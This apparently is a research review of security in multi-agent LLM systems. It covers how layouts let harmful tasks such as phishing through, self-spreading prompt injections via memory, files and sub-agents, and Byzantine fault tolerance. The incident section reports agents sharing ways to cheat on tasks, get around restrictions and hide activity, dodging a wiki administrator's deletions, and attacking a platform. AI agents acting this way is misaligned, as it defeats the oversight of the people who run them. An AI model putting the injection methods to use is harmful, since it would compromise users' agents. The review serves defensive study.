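*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents could see while keeping the tasks fixed. The threat was a user asking for something harmful, such as a phishing email. Nobody corrupted any agent or message, so the experiments tested whether a group would recognize that the request was harmful and refuse. The table shows how often groups built on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

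| Type of task | Harmful tasks | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 100 | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 160 | 9% | 18% | 43% | 21% |
| Using a desktop computer | 44 | 5% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

The star was the most dangerous layout for browser tasks and the least dangerous group layout for the other two kinds of task. The desktop results are the weakest evidence because the star and the chain differ by only three tasks there.

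In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to extract confidential project details. An agent working alone refused. In the star, a coordinator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and text, and another to click "Send". Each specialist saw only its own instruction, which looked harmless, and the email went out. Hagag and colleagues think agents in the mesh refused more often because they could see the whole goal. In the chain of coding agents, one agent designed the program and the others wrote, reviewed and tested it. By the time the harmful request reached the later agents, it looked like an ordinary specification.

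Changing what agents saw had a large effect even when the layout remained a star. The agents completed 5% of harmful browser tasks when the coordinator passed its plan to a single agent that could use all the browser's controls, and 38% when it split the work between two specialists. The split also raised success on ordinary tasks from 83% or 93% (depending on how detailed the plan was) to 95%, so testing only ordinary tasks would not have revealed the danger.

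The ranking of layouts also changed with the model. The open model Llama 70B completed about as many harmful browser tasks in the mesh (36%) as in the star (35%), and the fewest in the chain (26%). GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and about 1% of harmful coding tasks in any of these layouts, so the layout could make little difference.

### Private and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues also compared private with fully shared memory. This is the most direct test of what happens when agents share situational awareness, because the agents, their roles and their links stayed the same. With private memory, each agent kept its own record. In a middle condition, each agent could also reread its own past reasoning. With full sharing, every agent could read what all the agents had done, observed and reasoned. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

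| Task and layout | Harmful tasks completed, private memory | With own past reasoning | With fully shared memory | Ordinary tasks completed, private and then shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31% | 32% | 33% | 98%, 95% |
| Browser, mesh | 7% | 11% | 8% | 81%, 98% |
| Code, star | 18% | 21% | 24% | 48%, 38% |
| Code, mesh | 21% | 19% | 15% | 54%, 62% |
| Desktop, star | 9% | 14% | 9% | 0%, 0% |
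| Desktop, mesh | 14% | 16% | 18% | 0%, 0% |

Sharing memory clearly helped only the coding mesh, which became both safer and more capable. The agents carrying out the work refused harmful instructions 32% of the time, up from 27%, perhaps because they could read each other's code. In the coding star, sharing memory reduced such refusals from 32% to 25%. Shared memory can give an agent the context to recognise a harmful task, but also what it needs to complete one.

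Hagag and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other models, though not on every type of task. Including GPT-4o, this gives 22 comparisons of private and shared memory. Sharing raised the rate of completed harmful tasks in 12 comparisons, lowered it in 5 and left it unchanged in 5. The rate rose by an average of about 3 percentage points in stars and half a point in meshes. The largest increase was for Llama 70B in a star, from 35% to 45%.

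This is weak evidence that sharing is harmful. Even if sharing had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about one time in seven, and none of the individual differences is large for the number of tasks tested. But it is reasonable evidence that a fuller picture does not reliably make a group safer. Switching from private to shared memory also lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate on ordinary desktop tasks, from 28% to 4% in a mesh and from 22% to 6% in a star.

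Nothing in the agents' memory was false, and Hagag and colleagues did not test poisoned memory or compromised agents. The comparison therefore leaves out the danger that matters most for a shared picture. A false entry could well produce different results, since every agent could read it at once.

### Agents that do not communicate

Links between agents also let them check each other's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools and computing budget equal. In one kind, agents worked independently and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the other three, agents debated as peers, worked under a coordinator, or did both.

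| Architecture | Error amplification | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer exchange | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

For the amplification figures, Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. The figures don't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply a smaller increase, as the last column shows, and the groups that communicated failed about as often as a single agent.

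The amplification of 17.2 also can't come from a cascade, since agents that never communicate can't mislead each other. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check between an agent's mistake and the final result. The rate of logical contradictions, in which an agent contradicts itself or its own premises, was 16.8% for independent agents, 11.5% for debating peers and 9.1% under a coordinator. This supports comparing agents' results, which is not the same as having many links. Adding links between peers to a group that already had a coordinator seems to have made matters slightly worse. Amplification rose from 4.4 to 5.1, and coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

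Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors (*p* = 0.66). It did interact significantly with how well one agent could do the task alone (*p* = 0.02), doing more harm where a single agent was already good. Neither result is strong evidence about errors, because the researchers used one amplification value per architecture. With only five values, a regression can't easily separate error amplification from other differences between architectures such as debate and hierarchy.

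### Shared sources and spare paths

Two studies from late 2026 help test these explanations. If the number of agents that start out wrong matters most, an error in a common source should do far more harm than the same error in one agent's input. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases using three Qwen models in six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The agents answered questions that require combining facts from several documents. The researchers gave false information either to every agent that read the common input or to only one agent.

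Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one did. Even the strongest model lost 21 to 33 points across the six workflows when all its agents read the false input. If the other agents still have the correct information, the group can usually limit the effect of one agent's error, whatever the layout, but it lacks this protection when they all read the same false information.

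The layout still affected how much accuracy fell when the error was in the common source. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the mesh's accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%, while that of a workflow in which agents gave each other feedback dropped from 34% to 28%. The mesh result shows that having many links doesn't protect a network when every agent starts with the same false information. Yu and colleagues picked these two cases as contrasting examples, so they don't establish that a mesh is usually the worst choice.

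Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, and combined these measurements along the links of the workflow. The combined measure predicted how strongly different groups of agents would react to an error, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Predicting this well required information about both the links and the behaviour of individual agents. A formula that related the original error directly to the final output, ignoring the steps between, had a correlation of 0.47.

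The other explanation is that dense networks are safer when they offer a second route to the same evidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, using faults instead of lies. In 15,882 of more than 29,000 trials, a planned fault caused a message between agents to be lost, delayed, damaged or incomplete. When such faults occurred, groups with a flat layout completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for groups that worked in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchies.

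Almost all of that advantage came from one step, when evidence is passed to the agent that verifies or decides. When that evidence was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher, and when it arrived corrupted, about 42 points higher. When a fault hit an instruction to act or an observation on its way back from a tool, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 points. In the flat layout, the deciding agent could often get the same evidence another way. The benefit disappeared when the same fault affected every path to the evidence.

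Switching to the flat layout made 19% to 27% of the failed trials succeed, while switching to a different model did so for at most 4.5%. But a second path helps only if an agent uses it, and agents often had no reason to look for one. When part of a message was missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The flat layout's results with faults may overstate how well it would resist an attacker, because a convincing lie, unlike a lost message, leaves no gap that an agent might notice.

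### The studies compared

| Study | Model or framework | Agents | What went wrong | What counted as failure | Could agents check? | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 6 | One agent gave a wrong answer | A right final answer turned wrong | Partly, as all had the question | More harm |
| Xie and colleagues, spread of an error | Six frameworks | 3 or 4 | The starting agent had a false notice | Agents relied on the notice | Some groups had a reviewer | Faster spread, similar reach |
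| Li and colleagues | Five open models | 5 in the chain and mesh | One channel carried false messages | A right result turned wrong | Poorly in customer service, well in debate | Less harm |
| Hagag and colleagues | Six models, mainly GPT-4o | 4 or 5 | The user made a harmful request | The group completed it | Only if they saw enough of the task | Depended on task and model |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine commercial models | Up to 4 in most tests | Agents made their own mistakes | Extra work and failed tasks | Yes, except when independent | Better than no links, but no steady trend |
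| Yu and colleagues | Three Qwen models | Several, in six workflows | One agent or all had false input | Lower final accuracy | Only if some had the correct input | Varied by workflow |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three model set-ups | Several, in three layouts | Messages were missing, late or damaged | The group failed its task | Where a second path existed | Less harm at the last handover |

Adding links did the most harm when one agent sent a wrong answer along all of them. It helped most when a single message went wrong and the correct information could arrive by another path. Designers worried about a compromised agent should therefore give more weight to Shen and colleagues' result, while those worried about lost or altered messages should give more weight to the results of Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. The number of links between agents matters less when the fault is in a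 source that every agent reads.

The studies also differ in how the group reaches a final decision, which the table leaves out. Suppose an error reaches two of five agents. A majority vote still gives the right answer, but if one agent decides for the group and is as likely as any other to be affected, the output is wrong 40% of the time. If the error reaches four agents, the vote is always wrong and the single decider is wrong 80% of the time. Cutting links so that an error reaches two agents instead of four would therefore improve a voting group's results more than a single decider's, while cutting its reach from two agents to one would not change the result of the vote. As a result, a study that measures how many agents an error reaches and a study that measures the group's final output can draw different conclusions about the same network and both be correct.

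All of these groups were also small. In a mesh of five, every agent is one step from every other, and even in a chain an error can reach the end in only four steps. An error therefore has little time to grow from one round to the next, and the theory of cascades predicts that networks differ most in this growth. Baumann and Starnini's simulations included 1,000 language-model agents, but those agents were deciding whether to share a political post, not working together on a task with a right answer.

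## How a compromise passes from agent to agent

A malicious instruction can spread further than a false report, which spreads only as far as agents happen to believe and repeat it, because the instruction can include a command to pass it on. Most such attacks begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads for its work. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside data as a single stream of text.

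### How an instruction differs from a mistake

If the road agent mistakenly reports that the north bridge is closed, the route planner will repeat the error only when the bridge is relevant. But an outsider's instruction could make the road agent add that same instruction to every message it sends, whatever the subject. It could also make the agent save the instruction in its memory, so that it takes effect again after a restart. If the road agent has permission to send email and open the charity's records, the instruction could make it send the donor list to a stranger. An attacker can also target the best-placed agent, such as the hub of a star network, whereas a mistake can start with any agent.

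The attacker's instruction has to get an agent to do something its safety training may lead it to refuse, while a false claim only has to be plausible. A compromise also has to meet the same growth condition as an error.

Messages are the most obvious route between agents, but shared memory can also carry an instruction. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can save a note from a doctored web page and retrieve it weeks later during a different task. Checking either conversation alone would miss the connection. Shared files pose a similar problem, and someone can also forward them outside the group.

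Agents can also create sub-agents, which are temporary helpers for part of a job. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) showed in *When Child Inherits* that a new sub-agent can inherit its parent's memory, including any malicious instructions in it. They demonstrated this on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal AI agents, and confirmed it with models from five other vendors. Creating a new sub-agent for each job therefore doesn't guarantee that it starts uncompromised.

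### From simulations to working agents

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Smith, in which a doctored image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated a similar attack with text, called Prompt Infection, in which malicious prompts copied themselves between connected agents.

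Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network (*AgentWorm*, 2026). They counted an attack as successful only if the victim stored the attacker's instruction in its settings, carried out the instruction after a restart, and included it in a later message. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Across the five models tested, the success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

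They also let the instruction travel along chains of agents, stopping each test after five steps.

| How the instruction travelled | Average number of steps (limit of five) | Success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| An add-on that each agent installed | 4.8 | 96% |
| A web page that each agent read | 4.1 | 86% |
| Text that each agent passed on itself | 3.0 | 74% |

An average of 4.8 means at least three quarters of the add-on chains reached the limit, so the test doesn't show how far they could have gone. Text weakened as agents retold it, with instructions growing vaguer and a coordinator's order becoming a peer's suggestion. Add-ons and web pages avoided this because every agent received the same original. But an attack that relies on one original is easier to stop, since removing it prevents new infections by that route.

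The agents did not recover on their own. In all 90 further trials, the stored instruction was still there after five restarts. Some agents also passed it on without carrying out its harmful command. Agents running Kimi-K2.5 sent the instruction to others in 55% of trials but ran its command in only 48%. Blocking harmful commands would therefore not be enough to stop the spread.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied their success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent, which gave reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2. They projected from these numbers that an outbreak could reach most of a population of 40,000 agents. The projection assumes that agents mix evenly and all use the same model, so it is much weaker evidence than the chains.

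### Instructions that change as they spread

A compromise can also be an idea that an agent adopts and then promotes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated process of variation and selection to produce such ideas, which ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. They then gave one to a single member of a six-agent coding team. The idea often spread when that agent could message everyone, but seldom when it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest. Much of the apparent spread was therefore one persistent agent persuading the other five directly, rather than a cascade from agent to agent.

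In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings, not their conversations. Some ideas survived ten steps mostly intact, while others kept spreading but changed in meaning. For example, a belief in American dominance turned into a concern for the type of computer and operating system the agents ran on. The infection rate did not fall as the original content faded. Counting only the agents that still held the original idea would therefore miss much of the spread, but counting every agent that passed something on would exaggerate the harm.

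Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the overall risk "real but currently limited".

An outside influence may not need a readable instruction. *Thought Virus* reports an experiment in which one of six agents received a prompt that biased it towards a concept, although the prompt's words seemed unrelated to that concept. The bias weakened as it spread but remained detectable throughout the network. A filter that looks for malicious wording could miss such an influence.

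### Spread through ordinary files

Agents can compromise each other without any direct link. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had a personal assistant with its own private memory. The assistants never exchanged messages and only read and wrote files, which their users shared during ordinary work. The researchers planted an instruction in one file. An assistant that read the file could save the instruction to memory and later write it into an unrelated document, which someone else's assistant then opened.

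| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs in which the attack travelled at least four steps | Estimated chance of each further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

These assistants don't send each other messages, but one file could eventually affect nearly all of them. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chains had eight steps.

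Limited exposure to infected files held back the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. Assistants that read an infected file took up the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger simulations, assistants infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. But 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the fifth that infected the most caused 69% of transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because another infected file could compromise the assistant again.

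These results show what a determined attacker might achieve. The main version of the attack depended on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the instruction's full wording in each new file. Without this service, the wording degraded at every step. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They abandoned a similar search for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost.

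Agents can also be linked by accident. Wu and colleagues examined 14 published set-ups for testing AI agents, many of which run each agent in a separate software container. In one set-up, two supposedly separate containers could exchange data over a network that the software had created by default. Another set-up put each container on its own network, which blocked the exchange. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so they showed that the route existed but not that an agent would find it.

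### An epidemic model of compromise and recovery

Wu and colleagues adapted a standard model of infectious disease to describe how unsafe behaviour spreads. At any time, each agent is in one of four states.

| State | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| Susceptible | It has not received the unsafe plan |
| Exposed | It has received the plan but has neither acted on it nor passed it on |
| Infected | It is following the plan and can pass it on |
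| Recovered | It has returned to safe behaviour, or someone has isolated or reset it |

Recovery brings no lasting immunity, and an agent can become susceptible again after a reset.

The model doesn't require an attacker. An outbreak can start when an agent doing ordinary work tries a forbidden shortcut. If the probability of this, *p*, is one in 10,000 at each decision, the same arithmetic as in the 5% example gives a 63% chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. What follows depends on the reproduction number, which for a group of similar agents is

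*R* = *λq*/*γ*

Here *λ* is the rate at which an infected agent hands its work to others, *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe plan, and *γ* is the rate at which infected agents recover. An agent that hands over work twice an hour, stays infected for an average of three hours and passes the unsafe plan to 40% of recipients would infect 2.4 others on average. Because *p* does not appear in this formula, making agents less likely to misbehave on their own makes outbreaks rarer but not smaller.

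To learn about *q*, Wu and colleagues gave agents unfinished work in which a previous agent was about to do something prohibited, and told them to continue it. For comparison, they also asked agents directly for the same harmful act and gave them an ordinary task. Each model faced 20 scenarios, on topics including refunds and medical privacy. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited act.

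| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to continue harmful work than to start it on request. A model's refusal of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another agent's plan. The effect was strongest when the inherited work ended with a complete action ready to carry out. In 60 trials in which the researchers cut the record short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm but never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

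If *q* were between 40% and 95%, an infected agent would need to hand over its work only about one to two and a half times for the spread to continue. But the experiment covered only one handover, and it recorded whether recipients caused harm, not whether they passed the plan on. It also did not measure *λ* or *γ*. The low rates on ordinary tasks are uncertain too, because 20 trials without harm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a cascade.

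### When teammates make up for a compromised robot

One compromised agent does not always make the whole group fail. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated teams of two or three robots doing kitchen jobs, such as putting food in a fridge. They altered one robot's observations to include an instruction to break a mug and an egg. A single call to GPT-4o-mini chose every robot's next action, and the prompt always listed the robots' observations in the same order.

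The second robot took part in the sabotage in all five runs when the instruction was in the first robot's observations, but the first robot never took part when the instruction was in the second robot's observations. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the model had chosen the first robot's action before it reached the instruction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their set-up, in which the model received both robots' observations before choosing any action.

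With the second robot compromised, the unaffected first robot also took 35% more useful actions (22.4 per run, up from 16.6), although the team still failed every time. In a team of three with the last robot compromised, the other two both did more useful work, and the team finished its job in four runs out of five, compared with two out of five without an attack.

With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The extra effort also may not mean that the robots noticed a struggling teammate, because one model was directing them all and could have given the others more to do. Separate agents might not adjust so easily. In all four successful runs, the sabotage also succeeded, so anyone who checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have thought nothing was wrong.

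Giving each robot its own call to the model cut the rate at which the second robot joined the sabotage from 60% of runs to zero. But the robots still shared a memory. When the researchers reworded the instruction to fit the team's task, it entered the shared memory in all five runs, affected the second robot's stated reasoning in four and changed its actions in one.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

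Some reports of self-copying prompt injections describe tests rather than real outbreaks. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal attack-testing system, GPT-Red, had found injections of this kind. Agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

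However, deployed agents have exchanged unsafe strategies. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI agents used the site as a message board to tell each other how to cheat on tasks, get around restrictions and hide what they were doing. When an administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backups, and one directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept the episode quiet while it dealt with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

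Agents also used an unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face attack, which became public in July. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found roughly 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Agents sharing plans on a board might count as spread, whereas a single agent's escape from its test environment would not.

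No outsider took control of the agents in either incident, so these were not compromises in the sense used here. They are closer to the epidemic model's other starting point, in which an agent goes wrong on its own and others follow. It remains unproven that any agent followed another, because agents with similar tasks might have thought of the same shortcuts independently. Settling this would require records of what each agent had read before its behaviour changed.

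Outsiders have tried to reach deployed agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count does not show whether any agent obeyed an injection or passed it on, so these posts are not a documented case of an outsider's instruction copying itself from one deployed agent to the next.

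## Outvoting and filtering faulty agents

A group of agents is unlikely to keep out every error and compromise, so it needs a way to make good decisions even when some agents are faulty. It can use redundancy, giving several agents the same question and adopting an answer that a few faulty ones cannot change. Computer scientists have worked out how many agents, and how many links between them, this takes. They usually plan for Byzantine faults, in which an agent may behave arbitrarily, including telling different agents different things.

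### Why one liar defeats three agents but not four

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. They reduced the problem to one sender and several recipients. All loyal recipients must act on the same value, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the value they were sent.

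Three agents can't meet both conditions if one of them may lie. Suppose the road agent tells the route planner and the booking agent whether the north bridge is closed, and the two then tell each other what they heard. The planner heard "closed", but the booking agent says it heard "open". Either the road agent told them different things or the booking agent is lying, and the planner receives the same messages in both cases. If the booking agent is lying, the planner must act on "closed", because that is what a sound sender sent. Since the planner can't tell the cases apart, it must act on "closed" in both. By the same reasoning, a sound booking agent that heard "open" must act on "open". So when the road agent is the liar, the two sound agents act on different values.

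Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. The road agent reports to the planner, the booking agent and the stock agent. Each of these three passes on what it received to the other two and takes the majority of its three values. If the stock agent misreports what it received, the planner still has two correct values, one direct and one from the booking agent. If the road agent sends "closed" to two agents and "open" to the third, all three end up with two "closed" and one "open", so they all act on "closed".

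In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to cope with *f* faulty ones. Three agents cannot cope with one faulty agent. Six therefore cannot cope with two, because if they could, three agents could cope with one by each simulating two of the six.

With more liars, agents also have to relay what others say they heard, and the number of messages grows quickly. Lamport and colleagues' procedure takes 9 messages to settle one claim with one liar among four agents, 156 with two among seven, and 3,609 with three among ten.

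Digital signatures make the problem much easier. If the road agent signs its reports, the planner and the booking agent can show each other what they received. Two conflicting signed reports prove that the road agent lied, and both recipients can fall back on a default such as "unconfirmed". With signatures, sound agents can agree on what a sender said no matter how many others lie. But a signature covers an exact text, so agents have to forward the original report instead of a summary. A signature also proves only who sent a report, not whether it is true, so when agents vote on what each has observed, the sound ones still have to outnumber the liars.

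### Enough separate routes

The minimum of 3*f* + 1 assumes that every agent can message every other directly. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, showed that a network with missing links must have a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. With that connectivity, a sender can send copies of a message to any recipient by 2*f* + 1 routes that share no intermediate agents. The liars can spoil at most *f* of these, so at least *f* + 1 true copies arrive.

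Dolev's example of failure is a ring of four agents with one liar. The liar's two neighbours are not linked to each other, so the liar can keep giving them different versions of events. They can otherwise communicate only through the fourth agent, and neither can tell whether that agent or the liar is the one lying. A ring of any size has a connectivity of 2, while a chain and a star have a connectivity of 1. None of these networks can guarantee agreement if one agent lies and messages are unsigned.

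If messages are signed, the sound agents can agree as long as they can still reach each other through other sound agents. A ring network with one liar meets this condition, but a star network doesn't if the liar is the hub.

### Discarding extreme values

Sending every message along several routes adds traffic, and recipients have to keep track of the routes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), a simpler rule for agents that share numbers. The designer chooses *F*, the number of faulty agents to allow for. In each round, an agent takes the neighbours' values that are higher than its own and discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

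Suppose five fully linked agents estimate how many hours the southern road takes. Four sound agents start with estimates of 10, 11, 12 and 13, the fifth, a liar, always sends 100, and *F* is 1. With equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

| Agent's value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
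| 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

In later rounds the agent at 11.5 moves towards the others, and the group settles on 12. Without the filter, all four sound agents would hold 29.2 after one round and 90.5 after ten, because plain averaging lets one agent that never changes its value pull all the others towards it.

The liar still has a little influence. If it sent 0 instead of 100, the group would settle on 11. But LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the sound agents' values stay within their starting range, here 10 to 13, as long as no sound agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours. If two liars sent 100 and *F* were still 1, each sound agent would discard one lie and average in the other.

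### When the filter leaves nobody to listen to

The rule works badly in a ring. Suppose six sound agents hold 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, in that order, and *F* is 1. The agents at 11, 12, 13 and 14 each have one neighbour with a higher value and one with a lower value, so they discard both and keep their own. Only the agents at 10 and 15, which are next to each other, have a neighbour's value left to average. They drift towards 11 and 14, and the group never agrees, even though none of them is faulty. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same problem in teams of robots, where a robot with too few neighbours can discard every value it receives.

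More links don't always solve this. In the six-agent case of a construction by LeBlanc and colleagues, the agents form two triangles, and each agent also has a link to one partner in the other triangle. This network has a connectivity of 3, which is enough for Dolev's method to handle one liar. But if the agents in one triangle all hold 10 and those in the other all hold 13, each agent discards the only value that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value.

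W-MSR relies on a network property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. In a robust enough network, the filter can't cut both groups off from outside information at once. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), sound agents using W-MSR will agree if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, even when each has *F* faulty neighbours. To meet this condition with one faulty agent, a network must be 3-robust. A mesh's robustness is half its number of agents, rounded up, so the smallest 3-robust mesh has five agents.

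The table compares six-agent networks in which one agent lies and messages are unsigned. As before, the reproduction numbers are based on a 0.3 probability that an affected agent passes an error across each link.

| Topology | Links | Reproduction number of an error | Connectivity | Agreement guaranteed by relaying messages | Agreement guaranteed by W-MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0.54 | 1 | No | No |
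| Star | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | No | No |
| Ring | 6 | 0.60 | 2 | No | No |
| Two linked triangles | 9 | 0.90 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mesh | 15 | 1.50 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Removing links to slow the spread of errors can therefore prevent agents from outvoting them. Thinning the mesh to a ring brings the reproduction number below one, but the remaining agents are no longer guaranteed to agree if one of them lies. The linked triangles could balance these aims, provided the agents relay messages and track their routes. W-MSR needs more links because each agent uses only what its neighbours send directly. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this as the trade-off for a method that is practical to compute. Designers can limit the extra links by using the layouts in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), which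 achieve the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

The reproduction numbers apply only to agents that a single message can convince, not to agents that put every message they receive through a vote or a filter.

### Which structures withstood a faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) is an early test with language models that compared six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents exchange messages both ways, and 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain.

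Huang and colleagues attributed the hierarchies' advantage to their top agent, which could compare several agents' answers to the same sub-task. However, only two systems represented each structure, and the systems also differed in size and roles. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so no majority could outvote the faulty one. The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchies. Faulty agents harmed coding most, and one linear and one flat system did only coding, while both hierarchies also did maths, translation and text evaluation.

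Zhou and colleagues found the opposite ranking when messages were lost or damaged, with flat groups performing far better than hierarchies. The two results are compatible if performance depends on whether the deciding agent has more than one version of the evidence. That agent had several answers to compare in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies and a second path to the same evidence in Zhou and colleagues' flat groups.

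Huang and colleagues also told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct messages. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems tested.

### Getting language models to agree on a number

Language models often fail to reach agreement even when theory shows it is possible. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small Qwen3 models to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number, and an agreement was valid if an honest agent had started with the chosen number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

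Warning agents about possible liars made valid agreement less likely. With no liars present, groups of the larger model reached valid agreement 75.4% of the time without the warning and 59.1% with it.

When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four liars to eight honest agents, success fell further. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. Stalling does little harm if the group has a safe default, but if a delivery is urgent, an attacker may only need to cause a delay.

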